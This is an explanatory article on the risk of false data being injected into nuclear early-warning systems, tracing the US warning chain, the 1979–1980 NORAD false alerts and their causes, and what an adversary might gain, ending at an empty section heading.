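# False Data Injected by an Adversary into Nuclear Early-Warning Systems

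## How does nuclear early warning work?

A nuclear early-warning system is the set of satellites, radars, computers, communications links and people that detects a missile attack and reports it to a country's leaders. It is part of nuclear command and control, the arrangement by which leaders receive warning, make decisions and send orders to their nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, cites estimates that American nuclear command and control consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

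Leaders may have to act on an early-warning system's reports within minutes, so an adversary could try to deceive them through it. False data injection means deliberately placing false but plausible data in a system to mislead the people who rely on it. The worry dates back to at least 1980, when two US senators looked into a false alarm in which a faulty computer chip had made American warning displays show Soviet missiles that did not exist. They asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack if "stray and erroneous data" had come first. The answer depends on how a warning travels from the missile's launch to the president and who checks it along the way.

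### From the launch to the command centre

The most detailed public description of the American route is Strategic Instruction 534-16. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, issued it in 2011 and released a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, cautions that later orders may have superseded it and that newer computers and links may have replaced the ones it covers, but he thinks the main design still holds.

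Strategic Command splits the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out an event such as a missile launch from background noise (aurora, solar glare, interference) and known satellites. Discrimination means analysing the event's location, direction and other characteristics to decide whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres, by voice or from computer to computer. At each step, operators can reduce the number of anomalous reports by accepting lower sensitivity, but Strategic Command concedes that they can never eliminate them. Three decades earlier, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that a system sensitive enough to detect every launch will also pick up many other events.

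Satellites are the first to detect a missile launch. A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first four to seven minutes of flight, and Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, estimates that an American infrared satellite would register the hot plume about one minute after a Russian launch. Some of these satellites orbit in step with the Earth's rotation and watch the same region continuously, while others carry sensors on long elliptical orbits and watch a region part of the time. Operators first check whether the plume's infrared signature matches those recorded from earlier missiles. If two satellites view the same plume from different angles, which Strategic Command calls stereo coverage, operators can also locate it in three dimensions.

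The data come down through relay stations, some of them overseas, to a control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. Crews there analyse and validate each event before passing it on. A backup station can take over, and a third is meant to keep working in the disturbed conditions of a nuclear war. Reports travel from the ground stations by two parallel paths, a fast link for peacetime and a slower one built to survive an attack. Software at the receiving centre discards the second copy of each message.

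Once a missile's engines stop, the plume is gone, and radar takes over, bouncing radio waves off the missile and its warheads. The United States had seven ground-based warning radars in 2022, including ones in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, North Dakota and Greenland. According to Hart and Goldwater, the first reports of a combined Soviet attack in 1980 would have come from satellites. Reports from the coastal radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles would have followed within minutes, and those from the northern radars that watch for intercontinental missiles several minutes later.

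Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. Sunlight may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo, and falling space debris may return an echo without having had a plume over a Russian missile field. An accident that misleads one kind of sensor is therefore unlikely to mislead the other at the same time and place. The US military relies heavily on this cross-check. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive to the units that run the sensors, states that the infrared satellites cannot give unambiguous strategic warning by themselves. The cross-check has limits, chiefly against errors introduced after the sensors have collected their data.

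The satellite and radar reports go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command for aerospace warning. A team there matches reports of the same event and works out the size and direction of any attack. NORAD's commander then judges whether North America is under threat and warns both governments.

In 1980 the satellites and the main coastal radars also sent their data directly to three other command posts: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate. Duty officers at those posts could therefore compare the direct data on a submarine attack with the version NORAD had processed. They had only NORAD's version of the data from the remaining sensors.

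### The threat conferences

Officers decide what the data mean, and they do so in conference calls of rising seriousness. Hart and Goldwater described three grades.

The first and by far the most common type of conference is the Missile Display Conference, in which the duty officers of the four command posts compare their information. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes NORAD's command director immediately calling the sensor sites while the Pentagon opens the conference. The conference ends when NORAD's commander judges whether the data indicate a threat to North America.

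If a threat seems possible, a Threat Assessment Conference brings in more senior people, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts the first steps to protect the forces, such as preparing command aircraft for takeoff. The final level is a Missile Attack Conference, which includes the president. None had taken place when the senators reported in October 1980.

Their figures indicate how much the early calls filter out. From January 1979 through June 1980, there were 3,703 routine display conferences about harmless events or changes to the sensors. Another 147 dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. In those eighteen months, officers escalated to a Threat Assessment Conference four times, or about once for every thousand display conferences.

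One of the four conferences concerned real missiles. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands during troop training, and the projected track of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memorandum published by the nongovernmental National Security Archive, the conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles were coming down on Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

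These numbers date from 1980, and the conference names may also be out of date, since Strategic Command's 2011 instruction refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences. Hayes found no current public count to compare with the 1980 figures. The workload has certainly grown at times. Hayes reports that a quiet shift at Buckley now handles between six and twenty missiles, while combatants in recent wars may fire hundreds in a day.

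### Strategic and theatre warning

Those wartime launches fall under theatre warning, which serves forces and allies in a region such as the Middle East or the western Pacific and works to a different standard from strategic warning. Strategic warning covers a missile attack on North America and could lead to a nuclear reply. Strategic Command sees "little room for error" in it and wants every report to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. In theatre warning, short-range missiles arrive so quickly that commanders have chosen what they call "assured" warning, which means they want the fastest possible reports and accept that more of them will be false. This is sensible for soldiers who can take shelter, because going to a bunker needlessly does them little harm.

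Hayes doubts that anyone can meet the strategic standard. He argues that real-world information is normally degraded, and that it may be misleading to design procedures that assume it will be unambiguous.

Hayes also worries that the two kinds of warning share the same infrared satellites and control station, so a fault or cyber intrusion in that equipment could affect both at once. In 2011 the army had ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received satellite data directly and passed it to local forces, and each was another place where a false report could enter. Hayes writes that some experts in the 1980s were reassured by the loose links between regional commands, which might have damped an error before it spread. He fears that today's more centralised system could amplify one. He infers this from the system's layout rather than from any incident, so it is better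 read as a warning about design than as a finding.

### The time available and launch on warning

How much a false report matters depends on how soon someone must act on it. A long-range missile from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to shore in perhaps half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). If the president wants to fire back before the incoming warheads damage American forces or the command system, every step from first detection to launch must fit into that time.

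The president would have only a small part of the warning time to decide how to respond. He or she would join an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other advisers. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the head of Strategic Command would explain the options for a response, but the decision is the president's alone. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, a critical account of the launch procedure, estimates that the briefing may last less than a minute and that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

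Launching a response also takes up part of the interval. A 1975 RAND report, discussed by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from the president's decision until Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, reached high altitude at about seven minutes. These rough figures leave about 23 minutes for detection, assessment and decision in an attack from Russian soil, and about eight in an attack from a nearby submarine.

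Launch on warning means firing missiles in response to a reported attack before the attacking warheads land. It is meant to save land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target. During the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" the same way, and many writers still use the two phrases interchangeably. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes them by the evidence each requires. Launch under attack waits for reports from more independent sensors, which takes longer but makes a false alarm less likely.

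American officials have argued over whether to launch missiles on warning of an attack since intercontinental missiles were first deployed. Harold Brown, later secretary of defence, thought in 1970 that the practice would make an attack on the Minuteman fields "relatively risky and unattractive" for Moscow. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in a time of intense crisis, because of false alarms. William Odom, on the White House staff in 1979, thought the warning systems were not good enough to show that the country's missiles were under attack.

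Under President Reagan's 1981 directive, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would keep Soviet planners uncertain about what it would do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* makes clear that nothing since has obliged a president to launch on warning. Every later administration has nonetheless kept the option. Its critics point out that most American warheads are now on submarines, which a first strike could not destroy, so the country could wait and still retaliate. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, also stresses that a president could not cancel a launch order, once sent, after learning that the alarm was false.

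### Russia and China

Russia's system has the same two layers as the American one: satellites that detect the plume and radars that track the objects in flight. Its satellite program has had more setbacks. Soviet warning satellites entered full duty only in 1982, about a decade after their American counterparts, and a fire at a control centre near Moscow in 2001 cut contact with the satellites. Russia began launching a replacement series in 2015. When satellite coverage is thin, Russian officers must depend more on radar, which gives them less time and leaves them less satellite data to check it against.

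Russia also seems to put more weight on launching quickly. The National Security Archive cautions that Soviet strategy is largely undocumented. But Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who studied both sides' command systems, argued that launch on warning became central to that strategy as the sensors improved. Barrett reports that some Russian analysts believe only a prompt launch would keep the deterrent credible, because Russia's forces might not survive a disarming first strike.

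Much less is public about China. In its 2024 and 2025 reports on Chinese military power, the Pentagon described a shift towards launch on warning, though as late as 2023 most of China's nuclear forces had not adopted it. Little is known publicly about how Chinese officers would confirm a warning or how long they would take.

### How the picture can be false

A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening, whatever the cause. Some false alarms come from equipment faults or operator mistakes. NORAD told the two senators that its computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. Others come from natural phenomena or harmless objects. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported reflected sunlight as a missile launch, and in October 1979 an American radar reported a falling rocket body as a missile from a submarine.

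The remaining possible cause is an adversary acting deliberately. Failing chips produce random errors and sunlight reflects off clouds regardless of political tensions, but an adversary can wait for a crisis and shape the false data to resemble the attack the warning crew has trained for. Barrett mentions terrorists who launch a rocket that looks like a Russian or American one, or who attack the warning computers. In earlier work that he cites, he and two colleagues judged a false alarm from nuclear terrorism unlikely compared with other causes. That estimate is of little use for judging the risk from a hostile state, which would have far more skill and money.

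An adversary can inject false data by spoofing, which means imitating a genuine signal or source so that the receiver accepts a forgery, or by altering data inside a computer or on a link after genuine sensors have collected them. Jamming instead drowns a genuine signal in noise. It deprives the crew of information without supplying a false version, and they will often notice that something is missing. The terrorists' rocket is a different case, because the sensors would correctly report a real object and people would be deceived about what it was.

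Early warning can fail through a false alarm or through a missed attack, which is a real attack that nobody reports or that leaders do not believe. Strategic Command counts both as failures by the crew, calling the first a "false report" and the second a "mission failure". The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that a president short of time could order a nuclear response to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack. A crew that demands more proof before it reports will raise fewer false alarms, but it will also be slower to report a real attack and more likely to dismiss one. An adversary who keeps feeding a crew false alarms could lead it to demand more proof.

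## What happened in the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, and what did the Senate report fear?

### November 1979: a test attack on the live displays

Early on 9 November 1979, the warning displays at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The data came from a simulated attack staff were using to test NORAD's computers, and had somehow entered the live system. The system automatically relayed the warning, as designed, to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained this in a report to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*.

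NORAD's crew could not tell at once that the attack was false because the scenario was written to resemble a real raid. Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, and the National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 ballistic missiles. The Pentagon's command centre opened a Threat Assessment Conference. Ten fighters took off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, without the president.

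Officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and coastal radars. Within a minute they noticed that these sensors were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown said it took under six minutes to conclusively reject the alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and reports that the test data flowed for three.

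NORAD never established how the data got through. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote in March 1980 that four months of tests had not reproduced the failure. In his letter, which the Archive has published, he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

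Brown told Carter that a new rule had eliminated the chance of another such incident by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But on two consecutive days the following March, test data reached duty officers as real by other routes. Memoranda in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe both cases. On 5 March, the computer at a new coastal radar classified a simulated target as real. On 6 March, a switch at the satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position during a test. The Joint Staff blamed the operator in Australia, while William Perry, then the Pentagon's research chief, blamed a mistaken order from Buckley. No forces reacted either time. The crews immediately recognized the 6 March data as part of a test because the planners had told all the participants about it 72 hours ahead.

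### 28 May and 3 June 1980

A fault in NORAD's communications equipment, not test data, caused the alerts of May and June 1980. The fault first appeared on 28 May, when the display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and, at nearly the same moment, the display at the Pentagon's alternate command centre showed 9,000. The figures vanished before anyone could react, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Brown described the episode to Carter ten days later in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

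On 3 June the false figures came back and lasted longer. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, reconstructed the night's events in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), using Brown's memorandum, the Hart and Goldwater report and other declassified records. He took many of the exact times from Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper. His reconstruction follows, in Eastern Daylight Time.

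| Time | False figures on the displays | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:21 | Pentagon: missiles marked as no threat, for a few seconds | Nothing |
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC may have called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC sounded its alarm; bomber and tanker crews ran to their aircraft and started engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reported "all clear" |
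| 2:29 | SAC: display cleared at about this time | SAC ordered engines off but kept the crews aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 intercontinental missiles, all marked as having already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer opened a Missile Display Conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD assessed the information as false |
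| 2:49 | | The duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD gave a formal "no" |
| 2:57 | | The conference ended |
| 2:58 | | SAC ended its alert |

NORAD thus rejected the reported attack at least three times before anyone closed the matter. The layout of the equipment contributed to the delay. Warning data reached NORAD's own displays by a different route from everyone else's, so the false figures never appeared there. NORAD also had no way at that time to see what it was sending out, so its officers could vouch for their own displays but could not explain what SAC was seeing. The figure of 2,020 missiles was harder for SAC to check than the earlier ones because it supposedly came from the northern radars, whose data SAC received only through NORAD.

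Even so, nobody seems to have believed the figures for long. Brown told Carter that the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alert was probably false, because the same boards showed no report from any sensor. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had reached that conclusion within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the figures did not follow any sequence expected in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things.

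A duty officer opened a display conference 14 minutes after the first false figures and raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference ten minutes later. According to the senators, the display conference continued while the four posts looked for the source of the data. The officer then called the higher-level conference "as a way of terminating the incident" and of making sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation "way too generous" and sees no reason why the officers could not have ended the incident before the first conference, let alone the second.

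The higher conference required commanders to begin protecting their forces, so Pacific Command launched its airborne command post. Hart and Goldwater place the takeoff after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, while Podvig's timeline puts it three minutes before the formal "no". In either case, the crew took off more than twenty minutes after NORAD's first "all clear". They stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive.

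The president's command aircraft near Washington taxied into position for takeoff, and an officer then told the crew to hold. This comes from a fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June and that Brzezinski (1980), his national security adviser, passed to the defence secretary. Podvig places the order to hold at about 2:29, but by Brown's account the Pentagon's display had not shown any threatening missiles by then, so the aircraft may have taxied later.

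### 6 June 1980

After the 3 June alert, NORAD's engineers added a software check meant to catch the error if it recurred. They also ran the computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error. The error reappeared on the afternoon of Friday 6 June, and the new check did not catch it in time.

SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. About two minutes after the first false figure, SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. The Pentagon opened a display conference in the same minute, and NORAD gave its formal "no" a minute and a half later. The conference ended four minutes after the false figures first appeared, but the figures kept coming for another ten minutes. SAC kept its crews on alert until three minutes after the figures stopped, 17 minutes in all.

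The records differ on the details. Senators Hart and Goldwater date the first false figure to 3:38 p.m., while Budura gives 19:49 without naming a time zone. Because the minutes differ too, a time zone difference would not explain the discrepancy. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, lists a Threat Assessment Conference on 6 June. This is probably wrong, because Odom wrote that same day, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that officers had contained the event below that level, and the senators' list has no such conference either.

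Officials told reporters that each alert had lasted three minutes before other information showed it to be false, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*. The alerts actually lasted 33 and 17 minutes, though Brown thought the officers had needed only about three minutes to recognise the error.

### The failing chip

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts so that each could see that its line was working. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer called a multiplexer put NORAD's results into this format and sent them out. One of its chips, which cost 46 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The errors were random in both which figures changed and which command posts received them, so 000 might become 002 at SAC and stay 000 at the Pentagon.

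The continuous message let the crews notice a broken line, but one wrong digit in it could turn a routine check into a report of missiles in flight. NORAD later changed the message format and added a display of its outgoing messages, among other repairs.

The chip is the best available explanation, but it is unproven and does not account for everything. Podvig points out that a fault writing 2s over zeros should not have produced the 6 missiles of 6 June or the 9,000 of 28 May. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Hart and Goldwater nonetheless treated the cause as settled in October, relying on laboratory work that had ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins and pointed to the chip itself.

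In the days after 3 June, officials did not have even this explanation. When Carter asked what had triggered the displays, Brzezinski (1980) replied in *Missile Warning Incident* that the Pentagon did not yet know. He added that "the mysteries in this incident" and earlier ones had disturbed the department enough that it ordered a review of the whole system under Perry. The officers on duty that night could tell that the data were false, but not whether they came from a fault or from someone's interference.

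GAO's auditors looked beyond the failed chip and traced the false alerts of November and June to procedural errors and faulty software design. They judged that NORAD could have prevented all of them. They had criticised the computer program behind the warning system, known as 427M, for years. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had ordered NORAD to use standard military computers that did not meet its needs. Eight contractors worked on the system under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. GAO later testified that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the test attack appeared on the live displays. Before that incident, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money.

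Hart and Goldwater also criticised how the military bought computers, but they blamed federal purchasing law, which they thought guaranteed delay and obsolete equipment. They wanted an exemption for missile warning. GAO found no evidence that the purchasing rules had contributed to the delays or the false alerts. Its auditors had the better basis for judgement on this point, since they were working on their fourth review of NORAD and had looked specifically for such a link.

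Software that could not distinguish a simulation or a line check from a real warning would have been no more likely to detect a deliberate forgery. Errors continued after the repairs, and GAO told Congress in 1985 that "the false events have not stopped".

### The passage on stray and erroneous data

John Stennis, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked for an investigation two weeks after the second June alert. Hart visited the Pentagon and NORAD, committee staff went to SAC, and the two senators reported on 9 October 1980.

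Their yearly figures show that the crews' workload was rising. They counted 3,703 routine display conferences, 2,159 of them in the first half of 1980, a monthly rate nearly three times that of 1979. Calls about possible threats also became more frequent, with 78 in all of 1979 and 69 in the next six months.

NORAD estimated that computers produced two or three false messages a year, but this was an impression, because it had kept no records of them before June 1980. Podvig asks who had decided that these were random failures, and on what basis. Without records, nobody can now check whether all of them were random.

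The senators discussed injected data in a single paragraph at the end of their account of 3 June. They first praised the controllers for preventing any undue reaction, but noted "an air of confusion" after the officers established that the data were false. They wondered whether crews facing an unusual situation might "negate the effectiveness of the entire system" while searching for the source of the error. The controllers had coped well with erroneous data, but the senators asked, "could they have dealt with a real attack" if it had been "preceded by stray and erroneous data introduced into the system"?

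The senators did not say who would introduce the data. Podvig reads the passage as describing "what we would probably call a cyber attack these days". This is a natural reading, since only an adversary could time false data to arrive just before its own missiles. But elsewhere in the report Hart and Goldwater used almost the same word for an accident, blaming the November alert on the "inadvertent introduction of simulated data". A fault that happened to precede an attack would raise the same question. The report's next paragraph is about checklists and training, and none of the report's recommendations concerns sabotage. The passage is therefore better evidence that the senators saw a weakness than that they knew of a threat.

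The Senate report left its argument as a question, but the steps are easy to reconstruct. The argument begins with the incident the report had just described, in which a harmless fault occupied four command posts for half an hour, although hardly anyone believed the data. The fault led to two levels of conference, sent bomber crews to their aircraft and launched an airborne command post.

An adversary might cause the same confusion on purpose, but the senators did not examine whether one could get false data into the system. The faulty equipment belonged to NORAD's own computer centre, and the report gives no evidence that an outsider could have reached it. If someone did get in, the data would not need to be convincing. The figures of 3 June kept the conferences going even though they were absurd and included 220 missiles that had supposedly landed without anyone noticing an explosion.

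False data made with more care could do more harm. Two of the three signs that revealed the fault, the illogical sequence and the disagreement between command posts, came from the randomness of the failing chip. A forger who knew what an attack should look like could try to avoid both. The test scenario of November 1979 is the closest example in these records. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, contrasts it with earlier false warnings. That morning, displays at several command posts simultaneously showed the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Officers went straight to a Threat Assessment Conference, a step they took only after 24 minutes on 3 June 1980. They could still identify the error because the sensors had detected no attack.

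Warning can lose its value even if nobody launches anything. Hart and Goldwater stressed that warning would be useful only briefly, because submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts soon after the first detection. In October 1979 an officer telephoned Odom at four in the morning about a missile that seemed to have come from a submarine off Oregon. Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The alert of 3 June lasted 33 minutes, longer than the flight of a missile from Russia. If a real attack had begun while the command posts were arguing about the source of the false figures, they might have mistaken it for more false data until it was too late. The adversary would gain from the missed attack and would not want to provoke an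 American launch.

The events of June 1980 do not settle how likely that was, because no attack came. Some of the evidence is reassuring. The false figures did not interfere with the sensors, so real missiles would have appeared in the direct data that the officers were already watching. The bomber crews were in their aircraft, with the engines running for part of the time, so they were more likely to survive an attack than if they had been asleep in barracks. But NORAD took until 2:54 to give a formal answer to a question it had first answered at 2:28, and a real attack would have required a much harder judgement.

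On 7 June, four months before the senators reported, Brown told Carter he was determined that "repeated false alarms" should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. He was worried about crews losing trust in their displays over weeks, while Hart and Goldwater were worried about crews becoming confused within minutes. An adversary with lasting access to the system could try to cause both.

### Podvig's objection

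Podvig thinks the fear of interference does harm of its own. He argues that the assumptions behind a procedure matter more than the technology. American procedures were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and he believes it shaped both the checklists and the "sound judgement" meant to correct them. SAC's behaviour on 6 June is his best example. NORAD's engineers were trying to reproduce a known error, yet SAC sounded its alarm when the error recurred and kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended.

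If trainers also teach operators that false data may be the opening move of an attack, Podvig expects the lesson to "seriously affect their judgement", though he does not say in which direction. In the setting he describes, the obvious danger is that a crew would take a meaningless display as evidence of hostile intent rather than as a probable fault. That crew would have seen the absurd figures of 3 June as a reason to go on preparing for war. A crew that expects forgeries may also dismiss a real warning as one of them. Hart and Goldwater wanted crews who could handle an unusual situation, but Podvig's point is that preparing them for this one may make them worse at handling an ordinary fault.

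He also doubts that having people in the system guarantees much. The operators had direct sensor data showing no attack, yet they still gave considerable weight to random numbers on a screen. He suggests that a checklist might have helped if it had let them say that they did not trust the display and did not know why it was behaving that way.

Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's first response as prudent, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and starting an engine is easy to reverse. That defence is strong for the first minutes of 3 June but much weaker for the last 13 minutes of 6 June, when everyone knew the alert was false.

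### How close did the alerts come to disaster?

Officials insisted at the time that the alerts had not brought war closer. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, assured Carter on 13 June that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on the basis of ambiguous computer information. The automated parts of the system would occasionally mislead people, he wrote, but "human safeguards" would catch every false alert. He also noted that the precautions taken in June were far more limited than those of the 1950s and 1960s, when SAC kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

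Brown offered these sentences as talking points for answering questions, but a week earlier, on 7 June, he had called the situation "very serious" and said that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He had also advised that officials be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs with as little publicity as possible. The two memoranda are compatible, since he trusted the people despite distrusting the computers. But his evidence was only a handful of alerts, none during an acute crisis, which is too little to support a claim of "no chance".

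Hart and Goldwater agreed with him on the main point. They rejected any suggestion that the country had been "close to unleashing nuclear war" and thought that in a real sense the whole system had worked, since people had corrected the machines' errors. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy, a defence consultant who supports keeping land-based missiles, relies on their findings to argue that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated". He stresses that no Missile Attack Conference had ever taken place. He adds that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, and that American forces can survive a first strike and retaliate later. He was replying to Perry, the research chief of 1980, who went on to become defence secretary and later called for scrapping land-based missiles.

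Critics worry more about what might have happened on a worse day. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials might have launched bombers, or done worse, if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. He also thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape allowed the military to avoid admitting organisational faults. Bruce Blair saw the safeguards weakening in the late 1970s, as launch under attack became part of American war planning. Huessy's evidence does not refute either critic, because it shows that several barriers remained on quiet nights, and Sagan's concern is that they might have failed under strain.

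Some accounts describe a larger military response than the records show. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that on 9 November 1979 missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown told Carter within two weeks that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. He had reason to reassure the president, but he was in a position to know, and the National Security Archive's detailed account of that morning mentions only the fighters and the command aircraft.

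The best-known story from these months has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The count of 2,200 fits the June alert, when a faulty chip wrote 2s over zeros, better than the November alert, which showed 1,400 missiles, but the figure of 250 fits neither.

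After the November alert, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply was insulting. In a memorandum that may never have reached the secretary of state, he wrote that false alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by the "complacency" about handling them. In June 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet duty officers saw American forces going on alert and responded in kind. An unnamed defence official could not rule out a chain reaction and said only that he hoped the Soviets had "the safeguards we do".

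## What could an adversary gain by deceiving a warning system?

An adversary could inject data showing missiles that do not exist, which might provoke an alert or even a launch. Data showing no missiles might hide a real attack. Repeated false alarms might lead the warning crew to disbelieve a real one. An outsider might also use false data to start a war between two other countries. Some of these aims conflict. For example, a false alarm that sends bomber crews running to their aircraft makes a surprise attack on those bombers harder.

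Each aim exploits an error that warning crews can also make on their own. In *The strategy of conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a crew may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and provoke a war. On a fixed budget, guarding against one error generally means accepting more of the other. Schelling had honest mistakes in mind, but an adversary could work out which error a crew is more anxious to avoid and push the crew towards the other.

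### Provoking a launch

A nuclear rival has little reason to provoke a launch, because the missiles would land on its own territory. Neither side could expect to disarm the other in the exchange. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the American government, explained why in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987*. He argued that if the Soviet Union had struck first, it would have kept its remaining missiles ready to fire as soon as the Americans fired back, so the American missiles would have arrived too late to destroy them.

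A launch provoked by false data would be as futile as a launch under real attack. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Odom objected to launching under attack partly because the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". After a false alarm the silos would be full, but Soviet commanders would have up to half an hour to launch their missiles before the American ones arrived.

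The rival would also need the other side to launch on sensor data alone, which many American officials resisted. Around 1960 the planning board of the National Security Council thought it "essential" to avoid launching missiles on a false warning because, unlike bombers, they could not be recalled. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under President Kennedy, was reportedly furious when a general raised the idea. He said the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ensure that enough survived an attack. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* quotes Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, as calling the practice "technically viable" in 1969, but he too feared a false alarm. Launch officers were nonetheless training for it by 1972, and Bruce Blair recalled practising it a hundred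 times in his two years with the Minuteman force.

All this assumes that both governments are calm enough to compare war with peace. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) argued that in a crisis a government may instead compare two wars, one that it starts and a worse one that the other side starts. He wrote that accidents can lead to war only by triggering the decisions that cause it. A frightened government might strike first as insurance against that worse war.

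Schelling's comparison can be put as simple arithmetic. Suppose that a government expects to lose an amount *A* in a war it starts and a larger amount *B* in a war the other side starts, and that *p* is its estimate of the probability that the other side will attack if it waits. Waiting then has an expected loss of *p* × *B*, and striking first has a loss of *A*. Striking first looks like the smaller loss when

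*p* > *A* / *B*.

A government that expected a first strike to reduce its own losses by a fifth would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that an attack was coming before launching one. If it expected a first strike to halve its losses, it would need to be only a little more than 50 per cent sure.

False data would raise *p* without changing the losses, *A* and *B*. Schelling proposed changing the losses by having forces that could survive an attack. Their owner could then wait for better evidence, and the other side, knowing this, would be less afraid of a hasty decision.

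The arithmetic that explains how a provoked launch could happen also gives a rival another reason not to want one. A government that used false data to frighten its opponent would raise the chance of a strike on itself, and might then come under pressure to strike first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this kind of feedback could multiply a small initial chance of attack even between two rational players. For a nuclear rival, then, a provoked launch is better understood as a risk of the other kinds of deception than as a goal.

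### Provoking an alert

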